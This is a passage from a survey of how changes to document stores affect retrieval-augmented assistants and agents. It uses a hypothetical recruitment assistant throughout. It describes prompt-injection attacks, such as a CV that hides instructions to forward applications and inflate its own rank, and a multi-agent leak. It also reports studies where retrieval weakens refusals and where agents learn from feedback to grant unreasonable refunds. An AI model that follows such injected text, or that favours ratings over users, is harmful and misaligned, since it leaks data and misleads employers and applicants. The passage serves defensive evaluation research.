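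2. The reader opens one application at a time. The program accepts only a number and a "yes" or "no" from it.
3. Ordinary code calculates the scores and sorts the applicants.
4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks that Dana's address came from a trusted source and that Dana may see applicants' data.

Suppose one CV contains hidden instructions for the assistant to forward every application to an outside address and mark the other candidates down. The reader might try to follow them, but it has no email tool and no access to the other CVs. Whatever it writes, the program receives only a number and a "yes" or "no". The hidden instructions can still make the reader report 20 years of experience instead of two, which moves that applicant up the list.

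The planner's choices also matter. If the program includes a branch that emails applicants whose licence status is unclear, an applicant can trigger that email by being vague. The guarantee allows this because the branch was already in the plan.

### Permissions, boundaries and other weak points

The guarantee assumes that the operator has labelled sources and readers correctly. An applicant's reference saved in a trusted policy library would pass the checks as if the employer had written it. Hostile text can also arrive in the user's request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that planning before reading doesn't help if the prompt already contains hostile text, as it could if a recruiter pasted in part of an applicant's email.

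Joining several protected agents can also break the guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The first two agents handled the text as data, but the coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

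Each agent kept to its own plan, but the combined system still leaked the data. On the researchers' benchmark, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time when each agent was protected separately, and 0.0% of the time when untrusted data passed between agents through a separate channel. A 0.2% average is still not a guarantee, because an attacker needs only one route that works.

Checks that look at one tool call at a time also can't enforce some rules. One example from Nikolaou and colleagues is that every open security ticket must eventually be closed. An employer might similarly require a person to review every rejected application before the process ends. Nikolaou and colleagues add a stage that translates the program into a mathematical model and tests such rules on all its possible paths before anything runs. This stage is deliberately cautious about loops, so it can block some safe plans.

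The proof also concerns the design, and an implementation may fall short of it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python, a language whose flexibility makes it hard to prove where information flows. *CapLite* (2026) tested CaMeL with small models, and 20 of 13,935 attacks got past it. That rate is very low, but people may expect a "guarantee" to mean zero. Some attacks may need only false data in a step that the plan already contains.

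### What separation costs

CapLite, a similar but lighter-weight design, stopped every attack in those tests. It completed 29% of the tasks while under attack, about the same as CaMeL. Three less strict defences completed 35% to 41%, but let through 214 to 676 attacks. On these small models, the stricter guarantee therefore reduced task completion by roughly 6 to 12 percentage points. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the corresponding loss from their own multi-agent version tends to shrink as models improve, and is modest for the strongest ones.

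The increase in time and computation can be much larger. In *AttriGuard* (2026), tasks under attack took an average of 165 seconds with CaMeL and 11 seconds without it on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Llama 3.3 70B, they took 105 and 14 seconds. RobustRAG adds less overhead, and Xiang and colleagues found that it took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG.

Part of CaMeL's overhead comes from planning before reading any documents. Its planner must write out every possibility in advance, whereas an agent that reads as it goes can decide each step when it gets there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the design to agents that operate a computer's screen, reports that they generate about 35 times as much text with the design as without it, and attributes much of this to long plans.

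These guarantees make some tasks impossible. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that 34 of 41 defences can't handle tasks where the user wants the agent to follow a document's instructions. This is a problem for the recruitment assistant, because its job is to follow the policy library. If its planner can read the hiring policy, the guarantee depends on everyone who can edit the library. Otherwise, somebody must turn the policy into fixed criteria and update them whenever it changes.

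### Safe actions and false answers

A guarantee about actions doesn't make an answer true. The recruitment assistant may email the right person a ranking that a dishonest CV has distorted. The employer wanted the ranking, and a secure email doesn't help a qualified applicant who loses an interview because the ranking is wrong. Voting doesn't guarantee a true answer either, since ten pages written in good faith but now outdated will produce a unanimous wrong answer.

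Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede that a hostile CV can still raise its own rank, but they reply that an applicant could achieve the same by sending an especially attractive CV. Isolation limits a hidden instruction to what an ordinary false claim could achieve, and employers already have ways to check claims, such as asking to see the licence.

The reply is convincing for data leaks and for interference with other applicants' scores, but only partly right for the ranking. A recruiter can see and question a false claim of 20 years' experience, but hidden text may raise a score with nothing visible in the CV. The assistant would at least need to show the passage behind each extracted value, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest for summaries of candidates.

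When new applications arrive, an evaluator doesn't need to retest whether a CV can add an email to the plan, as long as the software, tools and permissions stay the same. The evaluator still needs to test whether the assistant reads those applications correctly.

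## Experiments that swap one document collection for another

The statistical bound limits how much a failure rate can rise when documents change, but it is often too high to be useful. Experiments can measure how much the answers actually change. Researchers keep the model, prompt and questions fixed, swap or edit the document collection, and compare the results.

### Separating the documents' effect from ordinary variation

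A language model's answers vary between runs, so an evaluator who runs each question once before and once after an update will mistake some of this variation for an effect of the update. Ning and Li's Snapshot Compatibility Audit corrects for this by running every question at least twice on each snapshot.

Let O₁ and O₂ be the two answers on the old snapshot, and N₁ and N₂ the two on the new one. Let k be 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they don't. For each question, the evaluator calculates

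within = ½ × [k(O₁, O₂) + k(N₁, N₂)]

across = ¼ × [k(O₁, N₁) + k(O₁, N₂) + k(O₂, N₁) + k(O₂, N₂)]

Excess answer churn is the average of (within − across) over all questions. It measures how much more answers differ between two snapshots than between repeated runs on one snapshot.

One question in Ning and Li's experiment was about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer in *Star Wars*. On the old snapshot the system answered "The Devastator" twice, which matched the reference answer. On the new one it answered "The Executor" twice, a different ship. Both pairs of repeated runs agree, so within = ½ × (1 + 1) = 1. No old answer agrees with a new one, so across = 0. The question contributes 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible value.

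Suppose instead that the recruitment assistant says twice on the old snapshot that a post needs a forklift licence, but on the new snapshot says so once and denies it once. Then within = ½ × (1 + 0) = ½ and across = ¼ × (1 + 0 + 1 + 0) = ½, so the question contributes nothing. With only two runs per snapshot, the one different answer could be ordinary variation. If each snapshot produced one answer of each kind, the result would be −½. Such negative values stay in the average, where they offset positive values from questions that seem to have changed only by chance.

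For exact agreement, the expected churn on a question is half the sum of the squared changes in each answer's probability. In the earlier forklift example, a new guide lowered the chance of a "yes" from 0.62 to 0.34. If the only other answer is "no", the expected churn is ½ × (0.28² + 0.28²), or about 7.8 percentage points. Single runs on the two snapshots would disagree 54% of the time, but two runs on the same snapshot already disagree 46% of the time on average, and the correction subtracts this second rate from the first. The result is much smaller than the 28-point fall in the chance of a "yes", so low churn is only weak evidence of stability when a system's answers already vary a lot between runs.

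### A web index grown from one part to seven

Ning and Li applied the audit to FineWeb, a large public collection of web text whose search index is split into seven shards. Their system first searched one shard and later all seven. For each question, it retrieved eight pages and passed at most 1,200 characters of each to DeepSeek V4 Flash. Ning and Li saved the retrieved pages before generating any answers, so repeated runs on the same snapshot could differ only because of the model or the service that ran it.

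The main test used 400 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set drawn from real search queries. A second language model judged whether pairs of answers agreed in substance, without knowing which snapshot each answer came from. Ning and Li also ran 200 questions from TriviaQA and later repeated 100 of the Natural Questions questions with another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Test | Questions | Excess churn in substance, points (95% interval) | Stable flips | Change in exact-match accuracy, points |
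|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 400 | 10.25 (7.2 to 13.4) | 40 | −1.50 |
| TriviaQA | 200 | 2.13 (0.1 to 4.5) | 5 | +1.25 |
| Natural Questions, V4 Pro | 100 | 8.75 (4.0 to 14.3) | 6 | +3.00 |

In a stable flip, the two runs on each snapshot agree, but neither old answer agrees with either new one. The 40 stable flips in the main test, a tenth of the questions, account for 10 of the 10.25 points of churn. Changes on the other questions nearly cancelled out.

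Accuracy did not show this because gains and losses also mostly cancelled out. In 46 of the 800 pairs of old and new answers, only the old answer matched the reference, and in 34 only the new one did, for a net loss of 12, or 1.5%. In another 155 pairs, the two answers differed in substance but neither matched the reference, so the change had no effect on accuracy.

The contrast arises partly because exact match is a crude measure of accuracy. A long answer can fail it despite containing the right name, and only about 15% of the Natural Questions answers matched on the full index. A better measure might have detected some of the changes among the other 85%. But gains and losses can offset each other under any measure, so an evaluator still needs to compare individual answers.

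Most answers stayed the same in substance, although the old and new sets for a Natural Questions item shared only 1.19 of eight pages on average. The sets shared slightly fewer pages for questions with stable flips than for the rest (0.83 against 1.23), but the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion. An operator who checked only the questions whose documents had changed most could easily miss the flips.

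Ning and Li also tested an intermediate index of three shards. The answers to twelve questions flipped when the index grew from one shard to three and again when it grew to seven, and six of them returned to the original answer. When asked about a new season of the television series *Gotham*, the system first gave a final season in January 2019, then said there was no new season, then went back to January 2019. If the recruitment assistant's answers changed this way, an annual retest could miss a rule that the assistant had misapplied for months.

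A changed answer may also be better. Asked who plays Jill Bigelow in the series *Line of Duty*, the system replied "UNKNOWN" twice on one shard and correctly replied "Polly Walker" twice on seven shards. Ning and Li therefore treat churn as a reason to inspect the answers rather than a measure of harm, and leave the acceptable level to each application.

The experiment isolates the effect of enlarging one index, but it can't separate the effect of size from that of the particular pages added, because the shards were always added in the same order. Nobody edited or deleted a page, and the added shards don't represent the passage of time. The system searched once per question, so the results don't cover agents. Both models came from one company. Retrieval slightly lowered accuracy compared with using no documents, which suggests the system was not a well-tuned product.

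No human checked the judgements of agreement, although an OpenAI model's judgements matched 96% of them on a sample of 50 questions. The 10.25 points are good evidence that answers can change substantially while the average stays steady, but they don't predict how much answers would change with an employer's policy library. An employer could run the same audit, but with 50 test questions instead of 400, the interval would be nearly three times as wide.

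### Rankings can last longer than answers

*Still Fresh?* reports more reassuring results for a collection that changed over a year. It uses 203 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow about LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models, and compares copies of ten code and documentation repositories from October 2024 and October 2025. Over that year, the main LangChain repository shrank by 67%, from 11,037 text chunks to 3,628.

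The researchers used 640 key facts that a language model extracted from the questions and their Stack Overflow answers. Another model checked which documents supported each fact. All but one of the facts still had support in 2025, so 202 of the 203 questions remained answerable by this test. However, much of the support now came from different sources. LangChain's own repository supplied 51% of the supporting documents in 2024 and 25% in 2025. For one question about an import error, LangChain supplied nearly all the relevant documents in 2024, but a competitor, LlamaIndex, was the largest source in 2025.

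The researchers defined "answerable" using key facts from the old answers, but didn't check whether those answers were still right in 2025. An outdated page that supports an outdated fact therefore counts as a success. In a policy library, the same test could give full marks to a store that still contained every expired rule.

The researchers also ranked 14 retrievers on both snapshots and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs (91 for 14 retrievers). On the share of relevant documents found among the top 50 results, tau was 0.978, or one reversed pair. On coverage, the share of key facts that the top 20 results support, tau was 0.692, or 14 reversed pairs. One retriever, BGE, rose from ninth to joint fourth on coverage, and the smallest Qwen3 model fell from fifth to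 ninth. Coverage is more closely tied than the other measure to whether a complete answer is possible, so its lower tau matters more than the 0.978.

Rankings may also stay similar while most systems get worse. Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues (2025), in *LongEval at CLEF 2025*, compared search systems on monthly data from the French search engine Qwant. Tau between the March and August 2023 rankings was 0.893, but nearly all the scores fell. The system that led in March scored 0.546 on a 0-to-1 measure that rewards relevant results near the top. In August it ranked third, with a score of 0.368, about a third lower. Rankings were less stable in a separate test on scientific articles, where tau was 0.500 between snapshots only a month or two apart. In both tests, the queries and relevance judgements changed along with the documents, so neither test isolates the documents' effect.

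These results are compatible with many individual answers changing, because a ranking compares averages. Suppose an employer tests two recruitment assistants on 100 questions, and one gets 80 right and the other 70. If each has lost ten right answers and gained ten others a year later, the scores and ranking are the same even though 20 of each assistant's answers have changed between right and wrong. The old test would still help the employer choose between the two products, but it wouldn't help an applicant whose case depends on one of the ten lost answers.

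*RAG Meets Temporal Graphs* (2025) tested systems on a collection covering 2020 to 2023, then added documents from 2024 and asked the same questions again. The main score of the paper's own system fell only from 0.599 to 0.587. As is usual, the paper doesn't give answer-by-answer results, so a reader can't tell whether about 1% of the answers changed or many times that number did, with gains and losses nearly cancelling out.

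### Edits with a known correct response

When a whole collection changes, it can be hard to decide which answers should change. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, avoid much of this problem by making small edits whose correct effect they can specify. The answer should keep its meaning if an edit leaves the necessary evidence intact, but should reflect the new fact or acknowledge the conflict if the edit inserts a contradiction.

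One study tested 11 kinds of alteration, including spelling mistakes, irrelevant sentences, contradictions, and different ways of cutting documents into passages. Some alterations changed the documents or the index before retrieval, and others changed only the retrieved passage. Across five question sets and 28,500 altered cases, the average rate of wrong responses ranged from 4.9% to 10.2%, depending on the question set and the stage of the alteration. Contradictions had the highest rates, from 11.5% to 27.6%.

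Some failures occurred even though the documents' wording had not changed. In one case, the system correctly answered that a minor ankle sprain was a runner's obstacle in marathon training. After the researchers shifted the boundaries between passages, it retrieved a different fragment and answered that the obstacle was balancing a job with running. Shifting boundaries across the index produced wrong responses in 7% to 11% of cases. An employer that rebuilds its policy index with new settings should therefore retest the assistant even if nobody has edited a policy.

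Kim and colleagues also tried RAGAS, a common toolkit that scores answers one at a time. Its best measure scored 0.57 at detecting these faults, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while their before-and-after comparison scored at least 0.93. The test somewhat favours their method because they kept only questions that the system had first answered correctly. For harmless edits, checking whether the answer had changed was therefore almost the same as checking whether it was right.

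Because of that selection, the rates also don't describe all the questions a system might face. The system used one model, GPT-5-mini, and normally retrieved only one passage, which made it unusually dependent on where a passage begins and ends. Retrieving five passages fixed about a third of the faults caused by changes made before retrieval. Unlike Ning and Li, the researchers didn't subtract ordinary variation. They required consistent results across ten trials before including a question, but some of the later failures may still be due to chance.

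In tests of contradictions, an assistant passes if it adopts a newly inserted fact. This is right if human resources has corrected a rule, but wrong if an applicant has planted a lie. An evaluator therefore has to specify who made the edit before deciding which response is correct.

### Old and new versions side by side

Updating a collection often leaves old versions of documents in it. In *HOH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a test of this problem from monthly copies of Wikipedia. They found sentences whose facts had changed, wrote a question about each change, and kept both the current and the outdated passage.

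Models answered 10,000 questions using the current passage and either an outdated passage or a distracting one, on a similar subject but without the answer. Every passage carried the date of its last change, and the prompt included the current date and an instruction to prefer recent information. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers. Passages were ordered by relevance for the first two columns and by date for the last two.

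| Model | Current and distracting | Current and outdated | Current and outdated, newest first | Current and outdated, oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.2 | 83.0 | 90.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3 | 68.1 | 71.3 | 63.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.8 | 55.6 | 42.1 | 70.0 |

One outdated passage lowered accuracy far more than several distracting ones. With six distracting passages, the largest model still answered 92.6% correctly. Putting the newest passage first helped the Llama models but badly hurt Qwen, so changing the order of search results can change an answer even when the same two passages are present.

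Favoring recent pages in retrieval doesn't easily solve the problem. With ordinary keyword search, the top five results included a current passage for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. When Ouyang and colleagues lowered the scores of older pages, the share of questions with an outdated passage fell to 50%, but the share with a current one also fell, to 70%.

In the experiment shown in the table, the prompt always contains the current answer, so the errors come from how the model uses the passages and not from a failed search. The outdated passages were earlier versions of the same Wikipedia articles, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that real outdated material is more varied. The models date from 2024, and stronger ones may handle dates better. The experiment also can't show how often a search of an employer's library would return both the outdated and current versions of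 a rule.

*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) keeps the text of two Wikipedia revisions fixed and changes only the dates on which a system supposedly collected them. As the title indicates, this can change the system's answers. The result matters for saved web pages because an old page collected again today still has old contents. If the recruitment assistant labels a college's 2023 accreditation page with today's date, it may treat the page as evidence of the college's current status.

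### Questions about earlier dates

An up-to-date store can also make some answers worse. Liu and colleagues tested this with facts that changed between January 2024 and October 2025, such as who led a company or coached a team. They used models whose training data ended before 2024, so that the models had to get the newer facts from the store.

With GPT-4o and plain RAG, accuracy depended heavily on how many facts a question required:

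| Type of question | Without documents | With plain RAG |
|---|---|---|
| One fact at one date | 14.8% | 86.7% |
| One subject at several dates | 3.2% | 50.5% |
| Several subjects and dates | 5.1% | 25.4% |
| Events before 2024 | 61.3% | 9.9% |

Retrieval greatly improved answers about single recent facts, the kind a simple test is most likely to contain. It helped much less when the model had to combine facts. The scores for questions about several subjects come in steps of about 1.7 points, which suggests there were only around 59 such questions, so those scores are less certain than the others.

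Adding the store removed most of the correct answers about events before 2024. For example, the model may have learned that Bill Gates was the richest person in the world in March 2014, but the store contains only later holders of the title. Liu and colleagues built a system that prompts the model to recall relevant earlier events and adds them to a timeline of retrieved facts. It scored 64.0% on these questions but only 6.3% without the recall step, which suggests that the model still had the older knowledge but needed to be prompted to use it.

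A rejected applicant might similarly ask the recruitment assistant which rule was in force when they applied in 2023. If the library held only current rules, the assistant could not find the answer there and might apply today's rule instead. An evaluator who tested only current vacancies would miss this error.

The comparison isolates the effect of giving a model trained on older data a store of newer facts. Liu and colleagues did not run one system on successive snapshots, so their results don't measure how often its answers would change from month to month. They deliberately used old models, and a newer model's training data would already include many of the facts.

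### The same information on a redesigned website

An agent that browses the web also depends on how a site presents its information. If a professional body redesigns its online register, the recruitment assistant may fail to find a member who is still listed. A test on the live web would include such redesigns, but it couldn't separate their effects from the effects of changes in the information.

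Ishmam and Marino (2026) separated the two in *TIMEWARP*. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs representing different periods of the web. The 231 tasks and the underlying data stayed the same in all six designs, while the layout, page code and some of the steps needed to complete a task changed. Designs 1 and 2 imitate early websites, design 5 imitates a modern one with features such as pop-up advertisements, and design 6 has a minimal interface. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

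| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, reading page code | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, viewing labelled screenshots | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B, no extra training | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on design 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on designs 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |
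| People | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 |

The same model was much more sensitive to the design when it worked from screenshots than when it read the page code. An evaluator who tested the screenshot version on only one design would have reported a success rate of 21.4% with design 4 but 2.6% with design 1, even though both designs contained the same information needed for the tasks.

Another model became more fragile after training on design 1 alone. It did slightly better on that design than before, but its success on design 5 fell from 18.8% to 9.7%. A developer who tunes an agent to today's websites and tests it on the same sites could therefore mistake familiarity with a layout for general skill. Training on five designs gave fairly even results, including on the sixth, which the model hadn't seen. Some of the overall improvement may come from the larger number of training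 examples rather than their variety.

Ishmam and Marino tested only small open models, whose low success rates are weak evidence of how the strongest current agents would perform. The six designs also span decades, so the differences between them are probably larger than those an assistant would meet in a year. Each design changes the appearance, the code and the required steps together, so we can't tell from the totals which of these caused a particular failure.

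## Experiments on how retrieved documents affect refusals and harmful answers

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as a recruiter's question about how to screen out pregnant applicants without leaving evidence. They often test this without giving the model any documents, and an employer buying a recruitment assistant might rely on that test. Researchers have found that many models refuse less often when they also have documents to read.

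If the mere presence of documents weakens refusals, one test with documents attached would measure the effect for all later snapshots. But if the effect depends on what the documents contain, a change in the store can make the system less safe.

### Harmful answers from harmless documents

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. Each model answered once from its own knowledge and once with five paragraphs from Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether the answers were unsafe. Most models gave many more unsafe answers with documents. For Llama-3-8B, the rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the unsafe answers spread from 7 of 16 risk categories to all 16.

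Harmful material in Wikipedia explains only part of this. Two models classified the retrieved paragraphs and flagged something unsafe in 5.3% of the sets. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for five of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
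| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |

Llama-3-8B was four times as likely to answer unsafely when it had unsafe documents, but unsafe documents were so rare that 82% of its unsafe answers came from safe documents. Sometimes a model put harmless information to a harmful use, for example by turning a document about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases, it added harmful details from its training, despite the instruction to use only the documents.

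Gemma-7B appears safe here because it often failed to find the relevant information, and that failure looks like caution when the question is harmful. On harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, it refused 22% of the time and got only 42.5% right.

If the share of unsafe sets grew from 5.3% to 20% and the rates for each kind of set stayed the same, Llama-3-8B's overall rate would rise from 9.2% to 12.6%. This forecast is shaky because most of the unsafe documents were about malware, and the model may answer malware questions more readily whatever it retrieves.

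### Refusals with Wikipedia and the open web

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared models without retrieval to agents that could search Wikipedia or the open web. They used four small open models and GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the average refusal rate across the five models on two sets of harmful requests. Both agents in the table were built on the same software.

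| Requests | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 97% | 80% | 78% |
| SafeArena | 84% | 63% | 61% |

Nearly all of the fall in refusals came with the move from no retrieval to Wikipedia. Switching from Wikipedia to the open web, which is far less carefully edited, lowered refusals by only about two more points, well within the uncertainty for each model. Yu and colleagues concluded that the loss of safety is "largely independent of retrieved context itself".

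The controlled experiment behind this claim, by Yu and colleagues, is narrow. It used one model with 3 billion parameters, and varied how many documents the agent retrieved and how accurately it searched. Retrieving one document lowered refusals noticeably and retrieving more had little further effect, whereas An and colleagues found that models tended to become less safe as they received more documents. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, more accurate searches did not make the agent less safe. But the experiment did not vary the documents' topic. The agents searched in response to harmful requests, so they probably retrieved pages on the same subjects in every version.

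Adding search also changed the model's instructions, and Yu and colleagues suggest that an instruction to retrieve and answer may weaken the model's safety training. In another test, an agent with a different kind of retriever refused 36% of the SafeArena requests, compared with 65% for the same model in the original Wikipedia agent. The two agents ran on different software, so we can't attribute the gap to the documents. But it does show that retrieval can reduce refusals by different amounts, even with the same model and encyclopedia.

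### Controlling what the documents contain

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) varied the documents' content directly. They used a model to write harmful questions from Wikipedia articles, then put 346 of them to five open models under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the harmful answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random documents on subjects such as gardening. A majority vote of three other models decided whether each reply was unsafe.

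All five models gave the most unsafe replies when the document contained the answer and the fewest when the documents were random. With on-topic documents, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave about as many unsafe replies as without documents, or fewer, while Phi gave slightly more and Qwen clearly more. In one case, Qwen refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent when it had no documents. When given on-topic articles, it replied that they did not contain the answer and then offered its own steps.

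Indira Saravanan and Fraser also measured how often replies conveyed the specific harmful answer in the source article. This measure differs from the judges' verdict because a reply can be harmful without conveying that answer, and the judges passed some replies that did convey it.

| Model | No documents | Answer in document | On-topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
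| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The low figures for random documents are less reassuring than they look because the prompts told the models to answer only from the documents, so many refusals were about missing information rather than harm. For example, Phi refused a question about causing fatal car accidents as harmful when it had no documents, but when it had articles about gardens, it replied that they did not cover the subject.

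If a system refuses a request because the document store lacks the relevant information, the refusal may disappear once somebody adds a document that contains it. Evaluators who count refusals should therefore also record the reasons. A recruitment assistant that answers "the library has no policy on this" to every improper request could get a perfect score on the day of the test, but might comply with some of those requests after a policy is added.

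### Why the studies disagree

The four-condition experiment contradicts the broad claim that the retrieved content hardly matters. With the model and question fixed, changing the documents moved the rate of unsafe replies from its lowest level to its highest. The conflict with An and colleagues is narrower, because they also found that unsafe documents made models less safe. The two studies differ on harmless documents about the same topic, which made most models less safe in the earlier study but only some in the later one.

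The questions probably account for part of this difference. An and colleagues included requests that a model can fulfil from loosely related material, such as writing a speech that promotes climate change denial. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out requests to generate harmful content and asked for particular facts from particular articles, so a model without the right article may lack the information to answer.

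An and colleagues also used only one model to judge answers, while the later study used three judges, which agreed only moderately. On questions about financial crime, one flagged 23% of replies and another less than 1%. The two studies also used models from different generations, and the later study ran each test only once.

A third experiment helps distinguish between these explanations. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight open models a harmful request with a link to a real web page, and varied the page's topic and its stance towards the harm. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

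| Page | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Unrelated | 1.72 |
| On-topic, opposed to the harm | 2.25 |
| On-topic, neutral | 2.71 |
| On-topic, enabling the harm | 2.91 |

On-topic pages raised the score even when they consisted of warnings, while unrelated pages did not. One model refused to write a bomb threat until it read a page of emergency instructions for fire wardens, then wrote a detailed threat. The page contained only evacuation and reporting procedures, so the threat must have come from the model's own knowledge.

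Three of the models also appear in the four-condition experiment, and they show a similar contrast. Pages opposed to the harm raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 1.97 to 2.90, but raised Llama-3.1-8B's only from 1.76 to 1.93 and left Gemma-3-12B's almost unchanged. Differences between models therefore seem to explain much of the disagreement about harmless documents. However, neutral pages raised Gemma's score from 2.02 to 2.61. The pages also differed in length and source, so stance may not explain all of the differences in their effects.

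With the same pages, the average score was 2.47 when the text was already in the prompt and 2.66 when the model fetched it with a tool. This partly supports Yu and colleagues' claim that retrieval itself matters, but topic made a much larger difference.

### When a new document could weaken refusals

How much a store covers may explain how these results fit together. Wikipedia and the web contain something about almost any harmful subject, so a model connected to either retrieves on-topic documents immediately. Changing the store later may then have little further effect on average, as the small difference between Wikipedia and the web suggests.

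An employer's policy library is much narrower. When the evaluator tests the request about pregnant applicants, the retriever may find only pages about holidays and parking. If human resources later adds a guide to discrimination law with examples of unlawful questions, the same request will retrieve relevant material. Some models might then comply more often, even though the guide condemns the practice. This is a prediction, because none of these experiments tested a real library before and after such an update. An evaluator can check it before release by adding both on-topic documents and documents that contain the answer to a copy of the library, then repeating the harmful requests.

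Screening new documents for harmful content is unlikely to be enough to prevent harmful answers. Nawal and colleagues found that a standard safety filter flagged only 39% of the pages that directly enabled harm. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) removed unsafe documents from a search agent's results, and the agent's rate of harmful answers fell only from 32.4% to 31.7%.

Training worked far better. Zhan and colleagues rewarded a model for accuracy, safe searches, and safe, helpful answers, which cut the rate to 2.2% without reducing its accuracy on ordinary questions. Retrieval therefore doesn't have to weaken refusals. However, the model searched only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would hold if the documents changed.

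*Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) tests the opposite error, in which harmful text among the retrieved documents leads a model to refuse a harmless question. For example, the new guide to discrimination law might make the assistant refuse a legitimate question about maternity cover. An evaluator therefore needs harmless questions on sensitive subjects as well as harmful questions.

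### Larger and newer models

Most of these experiments used small or old models, and none tested a frontier model released in 2026, so their rates are no guide to the best systems of late 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided commercial models because their questions would have broken the suppliers' terms of service.

Retrieved documents seem to affect stronger models less. When Yu and colleagues gave Gemma models access to Wikipedia, refusals on SafeArena fell from 82% to 24% for the smallest version and from 91% to 70% for the largest. Nawal and colleagues repeated their test of opposing pages on six closed models. The harm score rose for all six, but by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet. The largest rise was 0.61, for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

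A small average rise can still matter in a system that handles millions of requests. But the large increases seen in small models may not occur in a current leading model, so an employer would have to test the model it plans to use.

### Notes that an agent writes itself

An agent that keeps notes can change its own behaviour without any new document from outside. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, work through a set of real software problems for three rounds and record the strategies it learned. Before the first round, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code and produced harmful code for 0.6%. With its notes in the prompt, it refused 54.4% and produced harmful code for 20.6%.

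The notes came from ordinary programming work, and nobody had tampered with them. A developer who checked only whether they helped the agent program would have missed the change. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues more generally that showing an agent is capable after such an update doesn't show that it is safe. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its notes as reference material and decide for itself, refusals recovered only to 66.9%. The experiment compares no notes with three rounds of notes, so it can't separate the effect of the notes' content from the effect of having notes at all.

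A second experiment followed a simulated customer service agent through 100 conversations and tested it after every ten. Its behaviour was stable through the first 50 but had become much less safe by the 60th. Between those two tests, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with good ratings. An evaluator who stopped at 50 conversations would have missed the change. Each test had only ten questions, so the exact timing is uncertain, but the refund and rating recorded in the logs are a plausible cause.

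Shao and colleagues also tested seven leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, on 40 cases with a record of past actions and customer feedback. On average, the models favoured actions that had earned good feedback over the interests of the user or the company in 72% of cases, but they never did so without the record. The researchers wrote the records themselves, so the test shows how models respond to misleading experience but not how often agents accumulate it.

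In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens as an agent adds to such a record. They started the record with a mix of accurate and misleading notes, asked three rounds of related questions on subjects such as health and finance, and saved the agent's answer to it after each round. In half the tests, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that gave unsafe advice or failed to warn of the risk.

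| Model | Feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 49 | 67 | 59 |
| GPT-5 | Biased | 49 | 73 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 67 | 55 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Biased | 66 | 72 | 80 |

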